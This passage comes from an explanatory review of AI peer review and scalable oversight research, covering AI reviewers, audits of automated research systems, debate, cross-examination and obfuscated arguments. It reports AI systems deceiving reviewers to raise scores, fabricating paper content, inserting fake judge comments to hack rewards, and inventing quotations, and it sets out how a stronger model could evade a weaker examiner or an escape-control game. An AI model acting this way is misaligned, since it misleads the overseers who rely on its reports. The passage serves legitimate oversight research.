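All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human reviewer was statistically significant (p = 0.009).

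The models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine. Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for the models. But it may also have helped the models, because a reviewer limited to five points can leave out the trivial ones.

The ratings are uncertain. When a second scientist rated the same criticisms, the two agreed on correctness 86% of the time but on significance only 60% of the time.

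These percentages are similar to precision, but nobody can calculate recall because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in the 82 papers. The closest substitute is the share of a human reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also made. A single AI reviewer made about 27% of them, and a second human made about 26%. The three AI reviewers combined made 46%, although they criticised the same part of the paper as the human reviewer in 83% of cases.

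About 26% of the AI reviewers' criticisms had no match in any human review, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. The models repeated each other's criticisms far more often than the human reviewers did, so a panel of AI reviewers would add less variety than its size suggests.

Access to the code made some of these criticisms possible. The AI reviewers could read the manuscript, supplementary files, figures and any submitted code, and could run commands. One of them examined a method for simulating molecules and found that the code passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking whether the solver could handle it. The reviewer then ran the code on a matrix with redundant rows, and the code failed. A reviewer with only the manuscript could have suspected this problem but could not have demonstrated it. The test shows that the method can break down, but not that this happened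 in the published simulations.

Kim and colleagues identified 16 weaknesses that recurred in the AI reviews but not in the human ones. Three of them explain most of the incorrect criticisms: the models didn't know a subfield's conventions well enough, lost track of material across long papers and supplements, or treated minor issues as serious. Letting the models question the authors might help with the first two. If a reviewer says a control experiment is missing when it is in a supplementary file, the authors can point to the file. In a one-way review, the mistake goes uncorrected until someone else checks it.

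Kim and colleagues also built a benchmark that applies the scientists' criteria automatically to newer models. Of the three they report, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest F1, at 50.5%, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 48.5% and GPT-5.4 at 41.4%.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 reviews by well-paid academics with Claude Opus reviews of the same papers. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* reports that GPT-5.5, used as the judge, picked the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors looked at ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

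GPT-5.5 may favour text written by another model, so the editors' verdicts are better evidence, though they cover only ten pairs. Both comparisons measure how good a review seems to its reader, and a thorough, well-organised review can still miss a fault in the data.

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with conflicting results. In one, covering 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the other, covering 40 cardiology manuscripts, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from models rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

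King and Worthington suggest that some journals could stop routinely using human reviews. An editor would instead read the paper, an AI review and the author's reply. The author could correct a mistaken criticism on the record, but there would be only one exchange, so the AI reviewer couldn't follow up on an evasive answer.

### Papers written by AI

When a model writes a paper, a good review score may be weak evidence that the findings are true. Jr. AI Scientist is a system that starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, runs experiments and writes a new paper. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) had an AI reviewer, DeepReviewer, score the system's papers. They scored 5.75, while papers from three earlier systems scored between 2.75 and 3.30.

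Miyai and colleagues nevertheless warn against using such systems directly. They checked the papers for invented content and submitted them to Agents4Science, a conference for AI-driven research. Both evaluations revealed important limitations. The risks they report from developing the system include gamed review scores and fabricated descriptions that are hard to detect.

A reviewer who sees only a paper's text cannot check it against what happened in the experiment. Jr. AI Scientist, for example, can make up to 50 attempts to improve a working version of its idea, and it stops when one beats the published method. Suppose that none of the changes has any real effect, but that each has a 5% chance of beating the published method by luck. If the attempts are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will succeed. If the paper describes only the winning version, a reviewer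 cannot tell how many attempts it took.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested the extreme case of papers with no research behind them. GPT-5 wrote papers with invented results, and o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 reviewed them. The reviewers read each paper once and could not see other files, run code or ask questions.

A paper passed if the reviewers' average score reached a threshold. Jiang and colleagues set two thresholds using 200 real submissions to ICLR, another leading AI conference. They chose the higher one so that the panel would accept real papers at about the conference's own rate of 32%. Papers that reach the lower one have an estimated chance of at least 50% of being accepted by human reviewers.

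Between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers passed the higher threshold, and between 49% and 82% passed the lower one, depending on how GPT-5 wrote them. Even the least successful group passed about as often as real submissions.

The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score. In each group, 31–52% of the papers were flagged by at least one reviewer. Most of these concerns came from o3, which still gave passing scores to 26–52% of the papers it had flagged.

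Jiang and colleagues then asked the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review, using 50 real papers and 50 fabricated ones. The share of papers with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%. But the share that passed the higher threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%, so an editor who looked only at the scores would have been worse off with this instruction.

The flags were weak evidence of fabrication. With this instruction, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers but also 45% of the real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fabrication by about 1.8. The equivalent figure for a rejection in Cohen and colleagues' trivia experiment is about 5.6. When o3 only had to detect fabrication and not write a review, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones, a ratio of about 1.2.

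Newer reviewers would probably catch more of these papers, but only where the fabrication leaves a trace in the text, such as an implausible number or two tables that disagree. A request for the raw results would be harder to satisfy because the experiments never took place. The generator would have to refuse or fabricate the files too, and a reviewer could check any fabricated files against the paper.

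In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) had AI agents work on questions from two research projects, and the projects' original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Those authors had studied the same questions, so they knew more about them than an ordinary reviewer would. Because people made these judgements, the case studies don't show whether a second model would have caught the same problems.

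### What each level of access reveals

How much a reviewer can find depends on which files it can open. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system for automated machine-learning research in which one model does the research and another reviews it. The system can give the reviewer the text of the paper alone, the text with supporting files such as results, or the whole repository, including the code.

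In the chatbot paper, the levels would reveal different faults:

| Possible fault | Text only | Text and result files | Whole repository |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The claim covers all chatbots but the experiment covered one | Visible if the paper describes the experiment accurately | Visible | Visible |
| The paper says 30 deceptive answers but the results file says 80 | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
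| The script counted 50 deceptive answers that it couldn't parse as "not deceptive" | Hidden | Visible only if the files include the raw answers | Visible in the script and the raw answers |
| Some test questions were also in the training data | Hidden unless the paper mentions it | Hidden unless the files include both sets of questions | Visible if the repository includes the training data |
| The generator trained twenty versions and reported the best | Hidden unless the paper mentions it | Visible only if the files cover all twenty | Visible if the logs still exist |

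The middle level can create false confidence. If the results file contains only the script's totals, the reviewer finds the number 30 in both the paper and the file. The match doesn't show that 30 is correct, because both numbers come from the same faulty script.

ARIS tries to avoid this with three audits:

1. A reviewer reads the evaluation code and its output. It looks for reference answers that a model made up, scores scaled by the model's own predictions, reported numbers that don't match the output files, metrics that the code never calculates, and conclusions that go beyond the experiments.
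2. Each claim is then marked as supported, partially supported or invalidated. A claim that failed the first audit can't count as fully supported until someone fixes the problem.
3. A new reviewer, with no memory of the earlier discussion, compares the numbers in the paper with the raw results and the settings of the experiments. It also looks for signs that the paper reports only the best run.

The third audit on its own could pass the chatbot paper, since the two figures it compares are both 30. The first audit could expose the faulty script because its reviewer reads the code. However, its list of five faults does not include counting unparseable answers as "not deceptive", so the reviewer would have to notice that unprompted. A failed audit affects how ARIS labels the claim but does not stop the research.

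A reviewer can miss relevant material even when it has the whole repository. Half the papers in Kim and colleagues' study came with 18 code files or fewer, but one came with 8,285, and losing track of long material was one of the AI reviewers' main weaknesses. An examiner could ask the generator which file labels the answers and start there. The generator might name the wrong file, but the examiner could open it to check.

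Some information isn't recorded in any file. A repository may show that the generator removed 40 test questions, but not why. An examiner could ask for the reason and then check whether it fits the remaining questions. For example, if the reason given is that the removed questions were duplicates, no duplicates should remain.

A reviewer can learn more by rerunning the experiments. Qazinform reports that researchers at SAI Labs had AI agents do this for papers accepted for oral presentation at ICML 2026. The agents identified the main claims in 168 papers, downloaded the available material and repeated the experiments where they could. They reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers that had at least five testable claims. The claims they didn't reproduce aren't necessarily false, since some of the necessary material may have been missing and the agents may have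 made mistakes.

Rerunning the original script would not help with the chatbot paper, because it would give 30 once more.

### Reviewers built into research systems

ARIS also uses its reviewer during the research. The first model produces a plan, some code or a section of the paper. The reviewer scores it and lists what needs to change, and the first model revises the work or runs more experiments. By default, this continues until the score exceeds 6 out of 10 and no critical problems remain, or until four rounds have passed. The recommended setup uses models from different families, such as Claude and GPT, because models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

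The reviewer opens the files itself because a summary by the first model could repeat that model's misunderstandings or leave out the part that needs checking.

Users can have the reviewer start fresh each round or carry over its earlier objections and check whether the first model has dealt with them. The second option is the closest ARIS comes to cross-examination, because later scrutiny depends on earlier responses. But the first model responds by changing the paper. If the reviewer finds a contradiction and the next draft removes it, the score can go up, whereas in cross-examination the contradiction would count against the claim. For example, if the reviewer finds that the chatbot paper's analysis leaves out 400 refusals, the first model could redo the analysis correctly or delete the sentence that mentions them.

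Yang and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which the model doing the research uses various methods to deceive the reviewer during their dialogue because it is trying to raise its score quickly. They added the audits to address both this and the misleading results that users had reported. They don't say how often the deception happened or how often it worked, but their experience suggests that an examiner should be able to check answers against the files.

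The published evidence that ARIS works is one overnight run of about eight hours on one paper. The system went through four rounds of review, ran more than 20 experiments and removed claims that the evidence didn't support. The reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5. The first model was trying to satisfy this reviewer, so the higher score could reflect better research or just a better fit with the reviewer's preferences, a possibility Yang and colleagues warn about. The removed claims are more direct evidence of errors caught, but the report includes no count or independent check of them.

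The run also doesn't show what the second model contributed. The first model might have removed the same claims if a user had told it to compare the paper with the results. To find out, someone would have to repeat the work with no reviewer, with a copy of the same model as the reviewer, and with a model from another family as the reviewer, giving every reviewer the same files. Yang and colleagues say their run is not evidence that reviewers from another family are better, and they leave a controlled comparison to future work.

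Google's AI co-scientist ranks research hypotheses through simulated debates, before there are any results to check. Winning a debate can make a hypothesis look more worth testing, but it can't show that the hypothesis is true. If a laboratory later confirmed the top-ranked hypothesis, that would be a success for the whole system, but it wouldn't show whether the debates had helped. To test that, researchers would need to rank the same hypotheses without debates and compare how the top choices from each ranking fared in the laboratory.

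Few systems have an outside check of that kind built in. Nine of the working systems that Ding and colleagues examined can complete a research cycle and start the next without a person. Seven of these just rerun experiments mechanically. An eighth has a check, according to its developers, but nobody outside has confirmed it. Only CAMEO, a 2020 system, has an externally validated check. It tests its predictions against physical measurements and doesn't use a language model.

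## Does looking for contradictions still work when the generator is stronger than the examiner?

A weaker examiner can catch a stronger generator's errors if it can compare the answers with something the generator doesn't control. If the examiner has only the answers, a sufficiently capable generator can probably defend a false claim without contradicting itself. The evidence for both statements is indirect, because most of it comes from games, forecasts and mathematics problems rather than from questioning a stronger model about a research claim.

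*LM vs LM* does not answer this question, because Cohen and colleagues never paired a weaker examiner with a stronger generator. ChatGPT had no obvious advantage when it examined the smaller, less capable LLaMA-7B. Depending on the dataset, the three-run vote caught 74–77% of LLaMA's false claims and 76–84% of ChatGPT's own. This is only a rough comparison because the two generators made different false claims. Cohen and colleagues expect the method to work less well with models under about 10 billion parameters, mainly because the examiner has to follow instructions and reason over a long conversation.

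### The case for a weaker examiner

Spotting a contradiction usually takes less skill than producing the claim. Someone who can't train a chatbot can still add up a paper's counts of honest, deceptive, refused and unreadable answers and see that the sum isn't the reported total of 1,000.

Defending a false claim is also harder than defending a true one. A true claim fits every other fact, so an honest generator only has to report what happened. A generator that knows its claim is false must work out what each answer would be if the claim were true, and then stick to it. If deception didn't fall to 3%, for example, the generator may have to reconcile that figure with the labels, the chatbot's raw answers, the logs and the time the experiment took, while the examiner needs to find only one mismatch.

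### How a stronger generator could escape

A generator that can predict the examiner's questions can prepare for them. The simplest way is to invent a complete data file, with 1,000 answers and a label for each, and reply to every question from that file. The totals, subgroups and individual labels will then all agree, so the examiner could ask any number of questions about the file without finding a contradiction. Running the chatbot again could expose the invention, because the generator can't control the new results.

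A stronger generator can also give answers that the examiner cannot assess. Suppose the examiner discovers that the 3% leaves out 400 refusals, and the generator replies that it applied a statistical correction for missing data. Deciding whether that correction suits the experiment takes much more skill than noticing the missing refusals. An examiner that defers to such replies will accept false claims, but one that rejects whatever it can't follow will also reject true claims, and more of them as the generator's work becomes more advanced. In the consultancy experiments in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, judges became less accurate as consultants grew stronger, which suggests that deferring is dangerous.

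Honest mistakes, like the one in the faulty scoring script, can be just as hard to expose.

### How quickly detection falls

A simple model shows how much depends on the quality of each question. Suppose the examiner asks *n* questions, and each has an independent chance *p* of exposing a false claim. All of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With seven questions, about the average in *LM vs LM*, a *p* of 0.2 gives a 79% chance of detection. If a stronger generator cuts *p* to 0.02, the chance falls to 13%. The examiner would then need about 77 questions to get back to 79%.

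Asking more questions also produces more false alarms. Even a generator with a true claim sometimes misreads a question or makes a slip. Suppose this happens on 0.5% of questions, and the examiner rejects the claim each time:

| | 7 questions | 77 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims caught if *p* is 0.2 | 79% | Almost 100% |
| False claims caught if *p* is 0.02 | 13% | 79% |
| True claims rejected | 3% | 32% |

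In practice, questions are not independent, because several answers may rest on the same mistaken belief or faulty file. If one question misses the error, the next probably will too. Suppose each question has a 0.4 chance of exposing half of the false claims and no chance of exposing the other half. The average *p* is still 0.2, but seven questions now catch 49% of the false claims instead of 79%, and no number of questions can catch more than half. When the chance of exposure varies between claims but the average stays the same, the share caught is always lower, because many of the questions that expose an error are about claims that the examiner would have caught anyway.

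Dependence can also help the examiner. An examiner that learns that there were 400 refusals can ask about them next, and that follow-up has a better chance of exposing a contradiction than a question chosen in advance. But a weaker examiner will sometimes fail to recognise that the refusals matter, and so lose part of the advantage of cross-examination over a fixed questionnaire.

### Games between unequal models

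Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied the capability gap directly in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They measured the general ability of 14 language models by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Under the Elo system, which is also used in chess, a player rated 400 points above another should win about 10 games out of 11. The models then played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight.

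| Game | The overseer's task | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Opponent's skill as general ability rises | Estimated success across a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Discuss with the other players who the hidden killer is, then vote | Improves | Improves more slowly | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge a three-round debate | Improves | Stays about the same | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains hidden behaviour | Improves slightly | Improves steeply | 10.0% |
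| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | Improves | Stays about the same | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest rate, at 51.7%, but this is barely better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. All four percentages are extrapolated from fitted curves, because they assume a gap of 400 rating points and the 14 models that Engels and colleagues tested span only 274. The models date from early 2025 or before.

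Debate also tests a weaker judge rather than a weaker examiner. Mafia is closer to cross-examination, because the killer must keep up a false story while talking with five other players. In Mafia, greater general ability helped detection more than deception. This is mildly encouraging for examiners, but it only means that an overseer gains more than its opponent when both improve. By the estimate in the table, a weak overseer still usually lost to a much stronger opponent.

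In Backdoor Code, each opponent had to alter a program so that it still passed its normal tests but gave a wrong output on one chosen input. Stronger models produced more working backdoors, but the overseers found them no harder to spot. The backdoors were often obvious to people, though, so the result may not hold for carefully hidden ones.

Engels and colleagues also ask whether a chain of overseers could bridge a large gap in capability. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a model stronger still. Every check must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

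Suppose each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and an overseer beats an equally able opponent 10 times out of 11. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, its chance is 50%. Adding a model halfway between them creates a chain of two steps, each of which succeeds 76% of the time. Both succeed 58% of the time, so the chain helps. But if the overseer has only an even chance against an equal opponent, the chain lowers its success from 9% to 6%. A chain of examiners can therefore help only if, for models of the same ability, finding errors is easier than hiding them.

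### Checking a chess engine that no human can beat

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested chess engines that play better than any human. A person can't tell whether such an engine has evaluated a difficult position correctly, but can tell when two positions must have the same value. For example, if neither side has pawns or can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning.

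Fluri and colleagues gave the engine Leela Chess Zero 200,000 positions of this kind, along with their rotations and reflections. Leela rates a position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In 0.09% of cases, its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5. In one position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move was played, its estimate fell to zero. At least one of the two estimates was badly wrong, and a person who knew only the rules of chess could have detected the error.

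These failures declined only slowly as the engine got stronger. When Fluri and colleagues let it examine eight times as many possibilities before each evaluation, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for positions likely to cause failures found up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did.

A weak examiner can therefore compensate for a small *p* by running many checks. With a *p* of 0.0009, seven random tests would find a severe failure 0.6% of the time, and 5,000 tests would find one 99% of the time. The rules of chess guarantee that the boards are equivalent, so false alarms are not a problem here. But a failure found this way shows only that the engine is wrong about some position, not necessarily the one somebody cares about. To reject a research claim, an examiner needs a contradiction that involves that claim.

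Forecasts allow similar checks. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sets of related questions about the future and counted strong violations of four rules. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together.

| Rule | GPT-3.5, share violating the rule | GPT-4 | GPT-4 told to consider the opposite question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
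| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall do so | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 was much more consistent than GPT-3.5 on the simpler rules but only slightly more consistent on Bayes' rule, which links four forecasts. The more complicated rules may therefore remain useful for finding contradictions in stronger models.

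The last column shows that preparing GPT-4 for one kind of check helped on that check but not on the others. An examiner may therefore keep some advantage by asking a kind of question that the generator hasn't practised. The evidence is limited because Fluri and colleagues changed only the instructions. Training could have broader effects, and the later work on forecasters described above removed most of their inconsistencies.

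Knowing what a model relies on can also make up for an examiner's lack of skill. Fluri and colleagues tested a small model that predicted whether a legal case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it relied on most, according to its internal attention scores, reversed half of its "no violation" predictions. An examiner with access to the generator's internals might likewise know what to ask about.

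Fluri and colleagues nevertheless warn against fully trusting a better model just because it passes simple tests of consistency.

### Checks that work against any generator

In some tasks, *p* has a minimum that the generator cannot lower, however skilled it is. Zhang and colleagues build their method on such tasks. They assume that the generator has unlimited computing power and may use any strategy, while a person with limited time and attention checks its claim.

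One of their examples, Freivalds' check, tests a matrix multiplication without redoing it. Suppose the generator claims that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, gives *C*. The ordinary method takes a billion multiplications of single numbers. The examiner instead picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes about three million multiplications. If *C* is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong *C* has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five such tests. A stronger generator can't improve these odds, because it has to state *C* before it sees *r*.

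Some tasks lack such a powerful check. Zhang and colleagues also describe a conference organiser who checks a schedule for conflicts by picking one of its requirements at random. If the schedule violates one of its 50 requirements, each check has a 2% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 149 random checks to get the risk of accepting the schedule below 5%, so it would be better to go through all 50 requirements once. Random checks save work only when an error affects many of the things the examiner might check.

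People also make mistakes when checking, and a generator with a true claim can still give an inadequate answer. Under Zhang and colleagues' rules, the examiner rejects a claim as soon as one check fails. If an honest generator and a careful person get through each round without a mistake 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is 90% after five rounds but only 5% after 149. A weak examiner therefore needs checks that are easy to carry out and likely to expose a false claim. Zhang and colleagues' proofs don't require the rounds to be independent, so the examiner can follow up on earlier answers, provided each round keeps a known chance of exposing a false claim.

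They also ran simulations in which one language model, the examiner, questioned another, the generator, about difficult exam questions. The examiner rejected most of the wrong answers that the generator had been told to defend. When the generator was trying to answer correctly, the answers the examiner accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others. A model's follow-up questions have no guaranteed *p*, so the proofs don't cover an examination that relies on them alone.

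Zhang and colleagues also exclude claims without a definite true or false answer, so their guarantees would not cover a dispute over whether a refusal should count as deception.

### What training does to the gap

A capability gap can grow during training. If a generator is rewarded whenever a weaker model accepts its answers, it can learn to exploit that model's weaknesses, which is a form of reward hacking. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the rewards.

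The generator, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each final answer was right and received no training. In the baseline, the judge read only the generator's solution. In the debate version, it also read a critic's attack on the solution. The critic received more reward whenever the generator received less. The generator and critic were the same model with different instructions, and training improved it in both roles. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained another copy of the model using the answer key.

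| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | What happened as training continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held up |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by the time training was 30% complete it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator didn't develop this behaviour, and the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

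The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, and the statistical test overstates the certainty of that difference because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy lasted. Researchers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop the baseline training.

The capability gap in this experiment was modest. The judge could solve 66.7% of the new problems itself, about eight percentage points fewer than the trained generator. In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest when there was a critic and the generator could reply to it, less long with only the critic, and least long with neither. With the critic and the reply, accuracy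 nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critic.

The arguments did not improve in the same way. When the judge was weakened, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator responded with capital letters and accusations. More rounds of debate made up for some of the judge's weakness, but a journal editor would be unlikely to want to rely on these exchanges.

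Earlier results from Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, seem less favourable. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this got worse during training. Carro and colleagues describe the outcome the same way. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (pieces of words), which made the task artificially hard.

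The two experiments disagree less than their main results suggest. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic had no word limit and soon won almost every debate because its long critiques persuaded the judge. The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but they still expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. A drawback of the limit is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

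Preliminary runs also suggest that the critic has to keep improving. Critics that stayed fixed while the generator trained did no better than the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. Neither experiment included questioning, but a fixed examiner might fall behind in the same way if the generator trains against it.

### Pairing a strong examiner with a weak judge

Developers could avoid the problem of a weak examiner by using one as strong as the generator and leaving only the judging to a weaker model or a person. Debate works this way, and Kenton and colleagues used the same model as both critic and generator, so the two were equally strong. The arrangement still depends on the examiner knowing something the judge doesn't, and on the judge being able to use that knowledge.

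Elasky and colleagues tested both conditions with five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The judge received the problem and the proposed answer, and in debates it also received a critic's view. The last column shows how much debate changed the average of the judge's two F1 scores, compared with input from the generator alone.

| Debater and judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change with debate, in points |
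| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B (code) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B (code) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 (logic) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

How much better a critic is than its judge at solving problems doesn't predict whether the critic will help. The largest Qwen model and gpt-oss-120B were each almost nine points ahead of their judges, but of these two pairs, only the Qwen pair benefited. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, critic and judge recognised wrong answers about equally well, and the judge checked much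 less for itself after receiving the critic's input. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

An examiner can also recognise an error and still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for persuading the weaker judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

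Questioning might make it easier to persuade the judge. A strong examiner could keep asking questions until the generator gives two numbers that cannot both be right, then show those to the judge instead of explaining why a statistical correction is inappropriate. The judge would then need only to recognize a contradiction, the same simple skill that makes a weaker examiner plausible. The critics in these two studies asked no questions, so the studies did not test this idea.

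Relying on a strong examiner also assumes that it can find the flaw and will report it, even when the examiner is a copy of the generator. The examiner may need to see more than the finished paper, because the paper doesn't show what the generator left out.

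## What if the flaw lies in an argument too large for either model to check?

An examiner as capable as the generator can know that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake behind it. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020). An obfuscated argument is long, and neither debater can feasibly find the few wrong steps that invalidate its conclusion, even if both know they exist.

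Suppose the generator in the chatbot paper supports the 3% with a 1,024-step analysis that covers how it labelled borderline answers, grouped the questions and corrected for missing data. Eight of the steps are wrong. The opponent measured a rate of 8% when it tested the chatbot on new questions, so it is confident that the analysis contains a mistake. But unlike in the dispute over a simple count, it can't tell which half of the analysis to challenge.

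If the opponent picks a half at random in each round, the part still under debate contains four errors on average after one round, two after two and one after three. After ten rounds a single step remains, and the chance that it is one of the eight wrong steps is 8 in 1,024, or 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of debates, the judge checks a correct step and the generator wins. The opponent would need about 380 debates for a 95% chance of reaching an error at least once. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can run that many checks might as well have both sides write out their whole arguments and check every step.

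### Why the judge can't tell who is honest

The judge can't side with a debater just for saying that an argument contains a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable time. An honest debater runs a quick test showing that the number is not prime, and proves that the test is reliable. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, picks a value *X*, and argues that the number has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. At least one of those statements is false, but the honest debater can't tell which, because anyone who could do so for every *X* could factor the number. If the honest debater says only that there is a mistake somewhere, the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

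Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding a mistake in the proof is much easier than factoring the number. In other cases the honest debater may have no such explanation. An expert might distrust an argument because of experience with many similar problems but be unable to pass that experience on to the judge.

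They also give a recipe that works for any false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that neither side can settle and that has about a 50% chance of being true, and then claims both *A* and "if *A*, then *F*". Exactly one of these is false. If *A* is true, it is the second, and if *A* is false, it is *A* itself. The debater then defends each claim in the same way, using new statements *B* and *C*, which produces four claims. Only one of the four is false, and which one depends on facts that neither side knows:

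| If | The only false claim is |
| --- | --- |
| *A* and *C* are true | If *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*) |
| *A* is true and *C* is false | If (if *C*, then (if *A*, then *F*)), then (if *A*, then *F*) |
| *A* is false and *B* is true | If *B*, then *A* |
| *A* and *B* are false | If (if *B*, then *A*), then *A* |

After ten levels, the argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom and exactly one is false.

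The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a relevant subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say and that may well be true even if the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano believe they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and they published three examples. The honest arguments were not obviously different. Two of them already contained about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the debaters' largest disagreement about the probability of a final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim. Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so they may have overestimated how well hidden the flaws were.

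### Why more questions don't help

Cross-examination, in which one side questions earlier copies of the other, stops a debater from changing what its words mean. It doesn't solve the problem of an argument too large to check, because the honest side still has to recognise the false step.

In an obfuscated argument, every term can be precise from the start, and the generator may even believe the argument. Its copies can then answer every question consistently, but they cannot identify which of the 1,024 steps is wrong if the examiner asks. Even if a question about a wrong step always exposed the error, seven questions about random steps would have only about a 5% chance of exposing one.

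The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP avoids this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold unless many of its steps are wrong. If a robust argument did fail, random checks would probably find at least one of its many errors.

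### Estimating where the flaw might be

The doubly efficient protocol of 2023 avoids obfuscated arguments by making a debater write out every step, which is expensive when the argument is long. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead change what the opponent has to do. A prover, in the role of the generator, argues for an answer. An estimator, in the role of the examiner, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

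1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with it.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
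4. A calculation shows how likely the whole claim would be if those probabilities were right. If this differs from the estimator's earlier figure in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
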